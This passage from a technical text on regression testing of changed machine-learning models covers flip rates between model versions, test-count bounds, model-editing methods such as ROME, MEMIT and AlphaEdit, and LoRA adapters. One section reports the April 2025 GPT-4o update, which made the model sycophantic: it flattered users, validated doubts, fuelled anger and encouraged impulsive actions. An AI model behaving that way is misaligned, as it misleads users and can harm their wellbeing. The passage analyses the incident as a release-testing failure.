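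Both versions answered the questions in six benchmarks, always choosing the most probable token to make the answers reproducible. The flip rates below are for the five main updates and are calculated only over the inputs that the old version got right.

| Benchmark | Task | Number of inputs | Lowest to highest flip rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MMLU-Pro | Multiple choice | 3,000 | 24.7% to 29.3% |
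| GPQA | Multiple choice | 448 | 29.4% to 47.2% |
| GSM8K | School mathematics | 1,319 | 2.6% to 23.6% |
| MATH | Harder mathematics | 5,000 | 5.2% to 55.2% |
| HumanEval | Writing code | 164 | 10.4% to 25.4% |
| MBPP | Writing code | 500 | 10.1% to 14.0% |

Accuracy rose in 29 of these 30 combinations of update and benchmark. The multiple-choice rates need some caution, because the models had to choose an option without first working through the question. On GPQA they also did little better than the 25% expected from guessing, so many of the old model's right answers were probably luck, and a second independent guess would be wrong three times in four.

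Sheng and Lu compared two groups of signals. The first group describes how uncertain one model is. An example is confidence, which is the probability that the model assigns to its chosen option or, for longer answers, the average log-probability of its tokens. The second group compares the versions on the same input. To calculate likelihood drift, they score the new model's answer token by token with both models and measure how much less probable it is under the old model. Representation drift measures how far the network's internal activity has moved between the versions. An input on which the models diverge strongly might seem a likely flip.

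Sheng and Lu measured success by AUROC, the probability that a signal ranks a randomly chosen flip above a randomly chosen input that did not flip. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A signal can score well just by repeating information already in the new model's confidence, so they used an added-value test. They fitted a simple statistical model (logistic regression) to predict flips from the new model's confidence alone, then fitted a second one that included the signal. They counted the signal as adding value only if it increased AUROC on inputs left out of the fitting.

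On MMLU-Pro, confidence alone reached an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.85, and other uncertainty signals rarely added anything. Confidence was usually weaker on the mathematics and coding tasks. The next table shows how much adding likelihood drift to confidence changed AUROC on those tasks.

| Update | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval | MBPP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 2.5 → 3 | −0.005 | +0.079 | −0.012 | +0.069 |
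| Llama 3 → 3.1 | −0.007 | +0.007 | +0.035 | +0.020 |
| Mistral 0.2 → 0.3 | +0.037 | +0.059 | −0.112 | −0.023 |
| Qwen 2 → 2.5 | +0.003 | −0.007 | +0.042 | +0.103 |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2 | −0.065 | +0.055 | +0.215 | +0.075 |

Every row and column contains at least one negative value, so the signal failed to help at least once in each task and for each update. The largest gain, for Gemma on HumanEval, is also one of the least certain because that comparison contains only 17 flips. Combining several cross-version signals rarely beat the best single one. Sheng and Lu conclude that no signal works best across tasks or updates.

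On multiple-choice questions, the difference between the two models' probabilities over the options detects flips only after both models have answered. It ranked flips with an AUROC of 0.91 or more on MMLU-Pro for nearly every variant and update. However, if the old model was right and the new one now strongly prefers another option, the flip has already happened, so Sheng and Lu rightly report this measure separately from the predictive signals.

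The five main updates cover small models released between December 2023 and April 2025, with any reasoning mode switched off. Much larger models that reason at length before answering might behave differently. Outsiders can't easily test this on hosted models, because their makers mostly don't expose the internal values that several of these signals need.

### Which tests to rerun

For the infusion pump, the engineer could decide to skip the battery monitor's tests before running the new program. A comparable decision here needs a signal that is available before the new model runs, and only signals from the old model are. On MMLU-Pro, the old model's low confidence predicted flips with an AUROC between 0.74 and 0.84. On HumanEval, the AUROC was between 0.44 and 0.64, which is close to chance. Many flips therefore occur on inputs that the old model answered with high confidence, and a developer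 who skipped those tests would miss them.

The other signals require running the new model on the input. If the developer already has the right answer and a program can check the output against it, grading the output takes almost no extra effort and is more reliable than any signal. A signal saves effort only where grading is laborious, for example because a lawyer or doctor has to read each answer. The developer can then use the signal to choose which answers the expert reads first. If the ranking is poor, the expert finds a regression later, but the developer would miss it altogether if they used the same ranking to skip tests.

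These results therefore give no basis for choosing which regression tests to rerun when a whole model is replaced. It is safer to rerun the full test set and compare the old and new models' answers on each input, as with the retrained pedestrian detector.

Regressions are harder to predict after release because the developer has no labels to show which inputs the old model got right. The new model's confidence may also be low on inputs that both models get wrong, which are not regressions. When Sheng and Lu included those inputs, the AUROC of the new model's confidence on MMLU-Pro fell from at least 0.82 to between 0.59 and 0.63. The AUROC of likelihood drift fell less in some cases, such as from 0.80 to 0.76 for one update on HumanEval.

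Sheng and Lu tested sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. In one school mathematics case, confidence caught 40% of the flips and likelihood-type signals caught 27%. In two coding cases, the cross-version signals did better, catching about 30%. But the old model also fails on some requests that the new one answers correctly, and only one of the three cross-version trials improved overall accuracy, by 1.8 points. Sheng and Lu chose the signals after seeing the results, so a developer could see weaker results in practice.

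### Tests by the company that uses the model

Suppliers can update a hosted model or the systems around it without changing the address or name under which customers call it, so a customer may not know that the model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes that the customer write a "production contract" listing what its application requires, such as valid JSON (a strict format for exchanging data) in every output. The customer then groups tests by the type of harm a failure would cause and blocks any update that scores below the minimum in any group, so a rise in average quality can't compensate for a failure in billing or security.

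This resembles the old practice of tracing tests to requirements, applied from outside the model. The customer can use the trace links to see which requirement a failed test puts at risk, but not which tests an update could affect, so they have to run every group of tests after each update.

Chishti and colleagues tested seven of Anthropic's Claude models with 25 hand-written prompts about authentication code, data validation and structured output. They ran each prompt three to five times through the public web interface and collected the answers manually. Authentication and database functions stayed stable between models, while outputs in strict formats changed more. For example, Sonnet 4 wrote JavaScript instead of the requested Python, and Opus 4.5 wrapped its output in an extra layer of data that a receiving program might not handle.

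The trial shows that a small team can carry out such a procedure, but it is weak evidence about how often updates cause harm. Some comparisons are between a small and a large model in the same product line rather than two versions of the same model. The team set its limits by intuition and acknowledges that it had no principled way to tell whether the prompts covered what mattered. A database function from Sonnet 4 passed all its tests one day and failed one the next, and the team suggests that the supplier made an unannounced change. With so few runs of a model whose answers vary anyway, chance explains the result equally well.

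### How much a passed test set supports

Suppose the new model passes every one of n tests. Let p be the probability that it fails on an input drawn at random from the conditions of use. If the tests are independent random draws from those conditions, the probability of passing all of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit on p, at 95% confidence, is the value at which a clean result would have had only a 5% chance:

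(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

If 1,000 tests produce no failures, the developer can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Supporting a limit of one failure in 10,000 inputs at the same confidence takes about 30,000 tests with no failures. For five clean runs of one prompt, the exact binomial formula gives an upper bound of 45% on that prompt's failure rate. The same calculation works for negative flips if the developer finds none.

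The bound applies only to the distribution the developer sampled. The 25 prompts in the Claude trial were not a random sample of anyone's traffic, so even a perfect score on them would not have bounded the failure rate. Developers also weaken the bound when they use the same test set to choose among several candidate models, because the chosen model's clean result may be partly luck.

Even a proper random sample can miss a small group of users. If one request in 1,000 comes from people who write in a certain dialect, and the new model fails on all of them, a sample of 1,000 requests has a 37% chance of containing none. The 0.3% bound on the overall failure rate would still be true. To protect that group, the developer has to know it exists and sample it separately.

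A mathematical proof that two networks' outputs differ by no more than a stated amount would cover untested inputs, but such proofs have so far been feasible only for much smaller networks. Testing also detects only the failures that someone has decided to check for, however large the sample. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI released a model with no release test for its most visible fault.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

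OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025, when the chatbot had about 500 million weekly users. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions, which the company recognised as a possible risk to mental health.

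OpenAI's goals for the update were fairly vague. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which OpenAI published a few days before its longer account, describes adjustments meant to make the model's default personality more intuitive and effective. The longer account lists candidate improvements in how the model used feedback, memory and more recent data. OpenAI made the changes through further training, in which the model writes responses, a set of reward signals scores them, and the procedure makes high-scoring responses more likely. One new signal came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

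OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. User feedback can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably encouraged sycophancy too. The company had tested many of the adjustments separately and each had looked beneficial, but its early assessment was that they tipped the balance in combination. Sculley's principle "Changing Anything Changes Everything" applies here to training objectives, so approving each change separately was not enough to approve the combined model.

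Before release, the combined model generally did well in evaluations on prepared datasets, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding, chat quality and personality. Users also seemed to like it in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results with those of the old one. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style than about sycophancy.

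No evaluation in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk for some time and was researching related problems such as emotional reliance, but it had not turned that research into a release test. The company weighed the testers' unease against the favourable numbers and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test sampled real users sending real requests, so a developer might have trusted it more than any prepared dataset. But OpenAI's measurements in such tests include the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training. If people give flattery a thumbs-up, training on those ratings produces more flattery, and the test then records an improvement. Adding more users to the test would have reduced random error but not this bias.

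By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded from user reactions and internal signals that the model was not behaving acceptably. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation, to reduce the problem quickly. On Monday it started to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours. Rollback can't undo the conversations people have already had with the newer version, but it is the only part of replacing a whole model that is easy to control. The old weights still exist, so a developer can restore the old model, including its known faults, without analysing what went wrong.

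In May 2025, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and treat hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even where the only evidence is indirect or comes from testers' impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some models before release, to improve its datasets and A/B tests, and to announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Neither account gives figures for how often the model was sycophantic before or after the update. A sycophancy test will help with the next sycophantic model, but the willingness to stop a launch when experienced testers feel uneasy, even if every metric looks good, is more useful for catching faults that nobody has yet named.

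## Editing a single fact in a language model

Developers use model editing to change one answer and leave the rest as they are, for example when a chatbot still names a firm's former chief executive. Switching to a new model may change any answer, and retraining a large language model to correct one fact costs far too much, so they alter a small set of weights directly.

Researchers represent a fact as a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Space Needle", "is in the city of" and "Seattle". An edit keeps the subject and relation and replaces the object. Many experiments insert false facts, such as the Space Needle being in Paris, because the model gives them a low probability before the edit, which makes its effect easy to see.

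The best-known methods first locate the part of the network that recalls the fact and then calculate a change to its weights. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which changes one fact at a time. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended ROME to thousands of facts with MEMIT. If the locating step worked reliably, it would connect a single requirement to the weights that implement it, a link that Aravantinos and Diehl could not find.

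### Finding where the model recalls a fact

The models in these experiments represent each token of the prompt as a vector, a long list of numbers, and pass it through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention adds information from earlier tokens to the vector, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately, adds its own output.

Causal tracing finds out which of these contributions matter for a fact by running the same prompt three times:

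1. In the clean run, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" and the researchers save all its internal vectors.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the tokens of the subject. In an example that Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) give in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, this lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 92.3% to 0.1%.
3. In the restored run, they add the noise again but put back one saved vector at one token and layer, and measure how much of the lost probability returns.

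Meng and Bau's team tested 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights. They added noise to the embeddings of each fact's subject, then restored individual internal vectors to their original values. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single vector in layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The team concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject when the model processes the last token of the subject's name.

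### Writing the new fact into a layer

The MLP's first weight matrix and a simple nonlinear step turn the token's vector into another vector, k. A second matrix, W, multiplies k to give the MLP's output, Wk. ROME treats W as a memory in which the key, k, encodes the subject and the value, Wk, encodes the information retrieved about it.

To make a model place the Space Needle in Paris, ROME computes a key and a new value. It obtains the key, k₁, by running the model on "Space Needle" after each of 50 short random texts and averaging the resulting keys. It then searches for a value, v₁, that makes the model predict "Paris" when v₁ replaces the MLP's output. The search also penalises changes in how the model continues "Space Needle is a", so that the model still treats the Space Needle as a landmark.

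Many different matrices would turn k₁ into v₁. ROME chooses the one that fits the other keys and values, K and V, as closely as possible:

minimise ‖ŴK − V‖, subject to Ŵk₁ = v₁

This problem has an exact solution that needs no further training:

Ŵ = W + (v₁ − Wk₁) · k₁ᵀC⁻¹ / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The matrix C = KKᵀ summarises the directions in which the other keys point. The solution adds a rank-one matrix (a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers), the simplest case of the matrices that low-rank adapters train. A developer who stores the column and the row has an exact record of the edit and can subtract it later. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes how the edit's rank-one structure may help to identify the altered layer from the weights even without a record.

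MEMIT relaxes the requirement that the new value be exact. As *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows, both methods pursue the same two aims, memorising new facts and preserving old ones, but MEMIT adds the errors on both together. It looks for the change Δ to the weights that minimises

sum over new facts of ‖(W + Δ)k − v‖² + λ · average over other keys of ‖Δk‖²

The sum over new facts is small when the edits succeed, and the average over other keys is small when the layer's old outputs stay the same. The number λ sets how strongly MEMIT protects the old outputs, with 15,000 a typical value. Setting the derivative with respect to Δ to zero gives

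Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

Here K₁ contains the keys of the new facts, R contains the differences between their desired and present values, and C₀ is λ times the average of kkᵀ over the other keys. MEMIT spreads the change over several layers (six in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights). It calculates the change to each layer in order, because changing one layer alters the keys that reach the next.

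### Tracing does not show where to edit

Hase and colleagues tested whether causal tracing identifies the best layer to edit for a particular fact. They traced 652 facts that GPT-J could output correctly, then used ROME to overwrite each fact at nine different layers in turn. They measured success by how much the edit raised the probability of the new object, as a share of the largest possible rise.

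Editing success generally did not increase with the tracing effect, although it should if editing works best where the model stores the fact. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. For many facts, ROME and MEMIT edits worked even though tracing located the fact outside the layers they edit.

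Much of the variation behind the 94.7% figure probably comes from the last layer, where editing fails. Average success was above 96% at every other layer tested. This makes tracing look less useful, since a developer can overwrite a fact at almost any layer. Hase and colleagues also tried a variant of the editing task designed to resemble tracing. In that variant, tracing results were related to editing success, but a fixed early or middle layer was still a better choice than the layer tracing suggested.

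Meng and Bau's team reported a strong match between tracing and editing, but they compared averages over many facts. Editing middle layers can work well on average even if tracing doesn't help choose the layer for a particular fact. The fact-by-fact result matters more for impact analysis. Unlike a trace link in code, causal tracing shows only where information about a subject passes through the network. It doesn't identify weights used only for one fact.

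### What the preservation term covers

Neither method can use the true set of old keys, because nobody has a list of everything a model learned in training. Meng and Sen Sharma's team assume that a random sample of inputs can represent that set. The experiments in *Joint Knowledge Editing for Information Enrichment and Probability Promotion* (2024) drew the sample from 100,000 pieces of Wikipedia text.

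ROME's formula shows what happens to any key k, sampled or not. The layer's output changes by

(v₁ − Wk₁) · s(k), where s(k) = k₁ᵀC⁻¹k / (k₁ᵀC⁻¹k₁)

The fraction s(k) equals 1 for the edited key. It is 0 only for keys where k₁ᵀC⁻¹k = 0, so all other keys receive some part of the change.

A small invented example shows how large that part can be. Suppose each key consists of two numbers and the layer outputs one number. The sample contains the keys (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the edit should raise the output for the key (2, 1) by 1. The last column uses MEMIT with λ = 3.

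| Key | In the sample? | Change under ROME | Change under MEMIT |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 1), the edited fact | No | 1 | 0.67 |
| (1, 0) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| (0, 1) | Yes | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | Yes | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| (4, 1) | No | 2 | 1.33 |

ROME makes the smallest total squared change to the outputs for the sampled keys, but two of the three outputs still change. The output for the unsampled key (4, 1) changes twice as much as the output for the fact the developer meant to edit. MEMIT changes the outputs for the other keys less, but makes only two-thirds of the requested change. The preservation term therefore limits the average change over the sampled keys but does not limit the change for other inputs. It also applies to the output of only one layer, and later layers can enlarge or cancel a difference before it reaches the answer.

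An engineer could calculate s(k) for every token of a prompt, but would first have to run the model on that prompt. This tests inputs one by one, so it can't bound the edit's impact on inputs that nobody has run. Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) accept the same limit in *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, which presents a method for stopping a model from reciting training text. They note that their edit "applies wherever the neuron is used", so they check other behaviour by experiment.

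### Protecting the sampled keys exactly

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) replaced the average with a stricter condition, requiring the edited layer to give exactly its old output for every sampled key. Suresh and Hariharan (2026) describe the method in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*. The method collects the sampled keys in a matrix K₀ and finds the null space, which consists of all directions at right angles to every sampled key. A projection matrix P removes everything outside the null space, so Pk = 0 for every sampled key k. AlphaEdit allows only changes of the form ΔP, and because ΔPk = 0, the layer's output stays the same for the sampled keys and any weighted sum of them. Further terms in the objective limit interference with facts edited earlier and keep the change small.

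In the example above, the three sampled keys span the plane, so the null space contains only the zero vector and AlphaEdit could not make the edit. If (0, 1) were the only sampled key, AlphaEdit could make the edit without changing that key's output, but the output for (4, 1) would still change by 2.

In real models, AlphaEdit treats a direction as empty when the sampled keys have almost no component along it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* that this makes the protection approximate. Suresh and Hariharan add that AlphaEdit computes the null space only once, from a fixed sample, and that the protection may miss the intended knowledge if the locating step picks the wrong token.

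AlphaEdit comes closer than ROME or MEMIT to bounding an edit's impact, because it specifies a set of keys and gives an algebraic reason why the layer's output for them stays the same. However, an engineer can't translate that set into a list of questions for the model. For some smaller ReLU networks, researchers have made edits with proofs that cover a stated region of inputs.

### How researchers measure locality

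The algebra doesn't determine how an edit affects other answers, so developers measure locality on test questions. Meng and Bau's team built a dataset, CounterFact, with 21,919 false facts to insert. Each fact comes with rewordings, to test whether the edit works beyond one phrasing, and with ten prompts about neighbouring subjects whose answers should stay the same. If the edit places the Space Needle in Paris, these prompts could be about other places in Seattle. The neighbourhood score is the share of these prompts for which the edited model gives the true object, "Seattle", a higher probability than the inserted one, "Paris".

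The table compares neighbourhood scores before and after editing. The AlphaEdit figures are from Suresh and Hariharan, and the others are from the two papers by Meng and colleagues.

| Method and edits | Model | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning one layer, one fact | GPT-J | 83.0% | 10.3% |
| ROME, one fact | GPT-J | 83.0% | 78.9% |
| ROME, 10,000 facts one after another | GPT-J | 83.5% | 50.2% |
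| MEMIT, 10,000 facts at once | GPT-J | 83.5% | 73.7% |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 facts in batches of 100 | GPT-J | 83.4% | 75.7% |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 facts in batches of 100 | Llama 3, 8 billion weights | 89.5% | 69.0% |
| AlphaEdit, 2,000 facts in batches of 100 | Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | 85.1% | 60.0% |

ROME is far more local than fine-tuning on the same fact, which made the model give the new object for most neighbouring subjects too. But a single ROME edit still lowers the locality score by four points, and AlphaEdit lowers it by about 20 points on Llama 3, even though it exactly protects the sampled keys. Suresh and Hariharan closely reproduced AlphaEdit's original locality scores, so the loss isn't a fault in their replication. They found that AlphaEdit's advantage carried over unevenly to newer model families, which they attribute to assumptions about architecture in the locating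 step.

A high locality score can also mean that an edit did nothing. MEND, an older method, kept a neighbourhood score of 83.0% after 10,000 edits, but the model had hardly learned the new facts.

The other common dataset, zsRE, contains question-and-answer pairs and tests locality with unrelated questions. Meng and Bau's team found that GPT-2 XL answered 24.2% of these unrelated questions correctly both before and after a ROME edit, and that every other method also scored between 23% and 25%. Researchers still use this score, although the team warned that it was not a sensitive measure of damage, because an edit mostly harms related subjects and the questions cover a wide range of topics.

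### What the usual scores miss

Liu and colleagues asked Llama 3 2,000 locality questions from zsRE before any edit and had another language model judge whether Llama 3's answers agreed with the official ones. About 33% did. For the other two-thirds, the locality test checks whether an edit has preserved knowledge that the model didn't have in the first place.

The scoring rules also poorly measure whether a model knows a fact. The strictest rule requires the dataset's exact wording, so "MIT" counts as wrong if the dataset has "Massachusetts Institute of Technology". Llama 3 could answer 33% of the questions correctly, but only 0.5% of its answers to those questions passed this rule. A more lenient rule feeds the dataset's answer to the model token by token and counts how many tokens the model predicts correctly. Under this rule, Llama 3 scored 40.6% on questions it could answer and 37.6%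 on those it could not, because the earlier tokens can make the next one easy to predict, as with "Technology" after "Massachusetts Institute of".

CounterFact's rule has a different weakness. If an edit makes the model answer a question with "Tacoma" instead of the correct "Seattle", the score stays the same as long as "Seattle" remains more probable than "Paris".

To see whether the scores respond to damage, Liu and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts into Llama 3 with MEMIT and varied λ, the strength of protection, over a 10,000-fold range. They compared the usual scores with two measures of how far the edited model had moved from the original. One is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the probabilities that the two models give to the next token after a question:

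KL = sum over tokens of p · ln(p / p′)

Here p is a token's probability before the edit and p′ its probability after it. If the original model gives two possible tokens probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2, and the edited model gives each 0.5, the divergence is about 0.19. It is zero only if the edit leaves every probability unchanged. Liu and colleagues use this measure as a baseline and don't claim it as new. They propose a measure that is easier to interpret, the share of the original model's k most probable next tokens that are still among the top k after the edit. Over a set of questions, with k = 1, this is the share of questions whose most probable next token stays the same.

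The results for CounterFact were as follows.

| Protection λ | CounterFact score | KL divergence | Same most probable token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No edit | 89.3% | 0 | 100% |
| 1,500,000 | 89.7% | 0.015 | 95.4% |
| 150,000 | 89.2% | 0.127 | 86.5% |
| 15,000 (typical) | 87.7% | 0.431 | 76.8% |
| 1,500 | 87.2% | 0.539 | 74.3% |
| 150 | 87.1% | 0.552 | 74.1% |

At the typical setting, the edits changed the most probable next token for 23% of the questions, but the usual score fell by only 1.6 points, which could make the edits look almost harmless. On zsRE, only 43.6% of the questions kept the same most probable token after editing, yet the usual token score rose from 38.5% to 43.4%.

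AlphaEdit matches MEMIT on CounterFact and slightly beats it on zsRE by the usual scores, but it does worse on both in the direct comparison. AlphaEdit leaves 71.2% of top tokens unchanged on CounterFact, compared with 76.8% for MEMIT, and 32.6% on zsRE, compared with 46.0%.

The new measures cover only the first token after the question, but a model that now begins its answer with "The" instead of "Seattle" may still be right. Liu and colleagues validated the measures by checking that they vary with the strength of protection, which is an imperfect guide to preserved knowledge. Still, comparing the old and new models on the same input is the right approach, for the same reason that counting negative flips is better than comparing two accuracy figures. The measures also don't require official answers, so a developer can apply them to real user prompts.

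### Prompts that share words with the edit

In ROME's formula, a key has a large s(k) if it resembles the edited key in directions that are rare in the sample. Prompts that share words with the edited prompt may well have similar keys even when they are about something else, so they are a place to look for side effects. Rizwan, Haider and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models*, using AlphaEdit on a modified version of CounterFact.

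For each edit, the researchers wrote two sets of prompts about other subjects, whose answers the edit should not change. One set kept the wording of the edited prompt but replaced the subject. The other asked about the same substitute subjects in very different words. The researchers then compared the next-token probabilities before and after the edit.

| Measure | Similar wording | Different wording |
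| --- | --- | --- |
| Most probable token changed | 56.6% | 49.3% |
| Share of probability moved, among the top 20 tokens | 56.1% | 49.3% |
| An edited answer appears in the top 50 tokens | 8.5% | 4.3% |

Shared wording made every kind of disturbance more common and doubled how often inserted answers appeared among the likely tokens for other subjects. The paper recommends testing an altered model with prompts that share words with the change but ask for something different. This advice helps a developer choose which tests to run first, but not which to skip, because the most probable token also changed on about half of the prompts with different wording.

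In Liu's tests, AlphaEdit changed the most probable token on 29% of CounterFact questions and 67% of zsRE questions, so the rate depends heavily on the prompts and the set-up. Some of these changes may replace one wrong answer with another, or one good phrasing with another. The rate was too high in every test to assume that other answers were unaffected.

### Many edits in a row

Facts keep changing, so a developer who edits a model once will probably have to edit it again. The sequential version of ROME that Meng and Sen Sharma's team tested worked well for ten facts and began to degrade at 32. In *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024), researchers inserted 2,000 facts into GPT-J one at a time. With both ROME and MEMIT, the neighbourhood score fell steadily and the model lost some of the earlier edits, though it lost about a third as many with MEMIT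 as with ROME. With ROME, a single edit could also disable the model.

In *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used MEMIT to insert 2,000 facts into Llama 3 in 20 rounds of 100. After each round they checked the edits and ran general language tests, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Edit success and test scores held up in the early rounds, worsened quickly after round 10, and had almost entirely collapsed by round 20. Liu and colleagues inserted 2,000 facts into a Llama 3 model of the same size in a single batch, and 97.4% of the edits succeeded, so the number of facts alone can't explain the collapse. In sequential editing, each round starts from weights that all the previous rounds have changed.

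Zhang and colleagues offer an explanation based on singular value decomposition, which splits a weight matrix into simple input–output mappings and gives each a strength. When they kept only the strongest mappings, which together made up 5% of the total strength, the model retained about 63% of its performance on the general tests. Random disturbances of equal size did much more harm to strong mappings than to weak ones. By round 20, the strong mappings pointed almost at right angles to their original directions.

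This fits the collapse well, although edits are not random disturbances and matching timing doesn't prove the cause. The team's remedy, REVIVE, removes from each edit any component that affects the strong mappings. With REVIVE, MEMIT still achieved 83% success on zsRE after 10,000 edits to Llama 3. REVIVE protects general abilities but does not guarantee that the model keeps any particular old fact.

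AlphaEdit also allows more edits before performance degrades, but it still has a limit. Suresh and Hariharan used it to make up to 10,000 edits, in steps of 1,000. Performance was stable up to 3,000 edits, the highest number in the original paper, and degraded after about 5,000. Large numbers of edits also weakened reading comprehension, everyday reasoning and the model's handling of requests it should refuse. A developer who had changed only facts about people and places would have had no reason to list refusals among the affected behaviours.

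Damage from edits accumulates, which makes old test results hard to reuse. A good locality score after 1,000 edits gives little assurance about the model after 2,000, even if every later edit looks harmless when tested alone. OpenAI had a similar problem with adjustments to GPT-4o that it had tested separately.

### Which other answers ought to change

Editing one fact can imply changes to others, but locality tests assume that everything outside the edited fact should stay the same. Cohen, Biran and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models*, call these implied changes ripple effects. They built a test set, RippleEdits, to check whether edited models make these changes, and found that prominent editing methods often fail to produce them. They say that their test set covers only a small fraction of the possible consequences, and suggest looking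 at chains of more than two steps.

An edit sometimes fails to change the same fact stated in reverse. After an edit to "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple", MEMIT needs a separate edit for "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Other consequences take more reasoning to identify. In this invented example, Ana Silva replaces Tom Berg as chief executive of a shipping firm.

| Question | Should the answer change? |
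| --- | --- |
| Which firm does Ana Silva run? | Yes |
| Who was the firm's chief executive in 2020? | No |
| To whom does the firm's finance director report? | Yes, if the post reports to the chief executive |
| Is Tom Berg a chief executive? | Yes, unless he has taken the same job elsewhere |
| Who will speak at the next shareholders' meeting? | It depends on the firm's habits |

The infusion pump's engineer could look for such consequences in a requirements document, but no such document lists what a language model should answer about a firm. The right answers to the last three questions also depend on facts that are not part of the edit.

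When an edit inserts a false fact, there may be no right answer about which other facts should change. If a model is edited to place the Space Needle in Paris, it could reasonably move the 1962 World's Fair there too, since the tower was built for the fair, or leave the fair in Seattle. Some such changes would count as damage on CounterFact, while their absence could count as a failure on a test of ripple effects.

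Researchers use the term "ripple effects" differently. *Efficiently Quantifying and Mitigating Ripple Effects in Model Editing* (2024) uses it mainly for unwanted side effects, while Cohen and colleagues use it for updates the model should make. *Why Does New Knowledge Create Messy Ripple Effects in LLMs?* (2024) compares how well an edit carries over to a related fact with how similar the gradients of the edited and related facts are. A fact's gradient gives the direction in which training on it would move the weights. Work on the problem continues, as in *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026).

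A better editing method could make more of the intended updates and fewer of the others, but somebody still has to decide which updates are intended. For a limited product, a developer can list the questions whose answers must change and those whose answers must not, and test both lists after every edit. For questions on neither list, comparing the old and new models can show that an answer changed, but not whether the change is a regression or a proper consequence of the edit.

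## Adding a low-rank adapter for one task

Developers often want a language model to do a new job, such as filling in an insurer's claims form from policyholders' letters, without otherwise changing its behavior. The usual method is fine-tuning, or training the model further on examples of the job. Full fine-tuning adjusts all the weights, while low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves them frozen and trains a small adapter, an added set of weights like the ones in MUSCLE. Developers choose LoRA mainly because it needs less memory, but because the adapter is small and separate, it can also seem to affect only the new job.

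### The frozen weights and the added product

Let W be the weight matrix of one layer and x the vector that reaches it. The layer normally outputs Wx. With an adapter, it outputs

Wx + BAx

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16,777,216 weights. At rank 16, A has 16 rows and 4,096 columns, and B has 4,096 rows and 16 columns. Together they contain 2 · 16 · 4,096 = 131,072 numbers, 0.78% as many as W. Training adjusts only these numbers. One of the two matrices usually starts at zero, so the adapter has no effect until training begins. Developers now commonly add an adapter to every attention and MLP matrix in the model.

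Ax is a list of 16 numbers that determines how strongly the adapter responds to an input. B turns those numbers into a change in the layer's output, so it determines the directions in which the output can move. *Behaviorally Effective LoRA Writes Are Sparse and Structured* (Sato, Tanaka and colleagues, 2026) found that only a few of these directions matter. When small models were trained further on mathematics problems, two or four directions per adapted matrix gave the best results. But that result concerns B, and an adapter that changes the output in only two directions can still do so for every input.

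The layer's output stays the same only if BAx = 0. When the columns of B are independent, as they normally are after training, this requires Ax = 0. That is 16 equations in 4,096 unknowns, and the solutions form a space of 4,080 dimensions. This space takes up no volume in the full 4,096 dimensions, just as a flat plane takes up none in a room, so vectors computed from real text will almost never satisfy all 16 equations. If any difference in the layer's output counts, practically every input is a changed input.

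### Small, removable and confined

By construction, an adapter has few trainable parameters, and a developer can remove it. Without BA, the layer computes Wx again, and the model behaves as it did before. If the developer has merged the adapter by storing W + BA as a single matrix, they need a copy of the original W to restore it exactly, because subtracting BA can leave small rounding errors.

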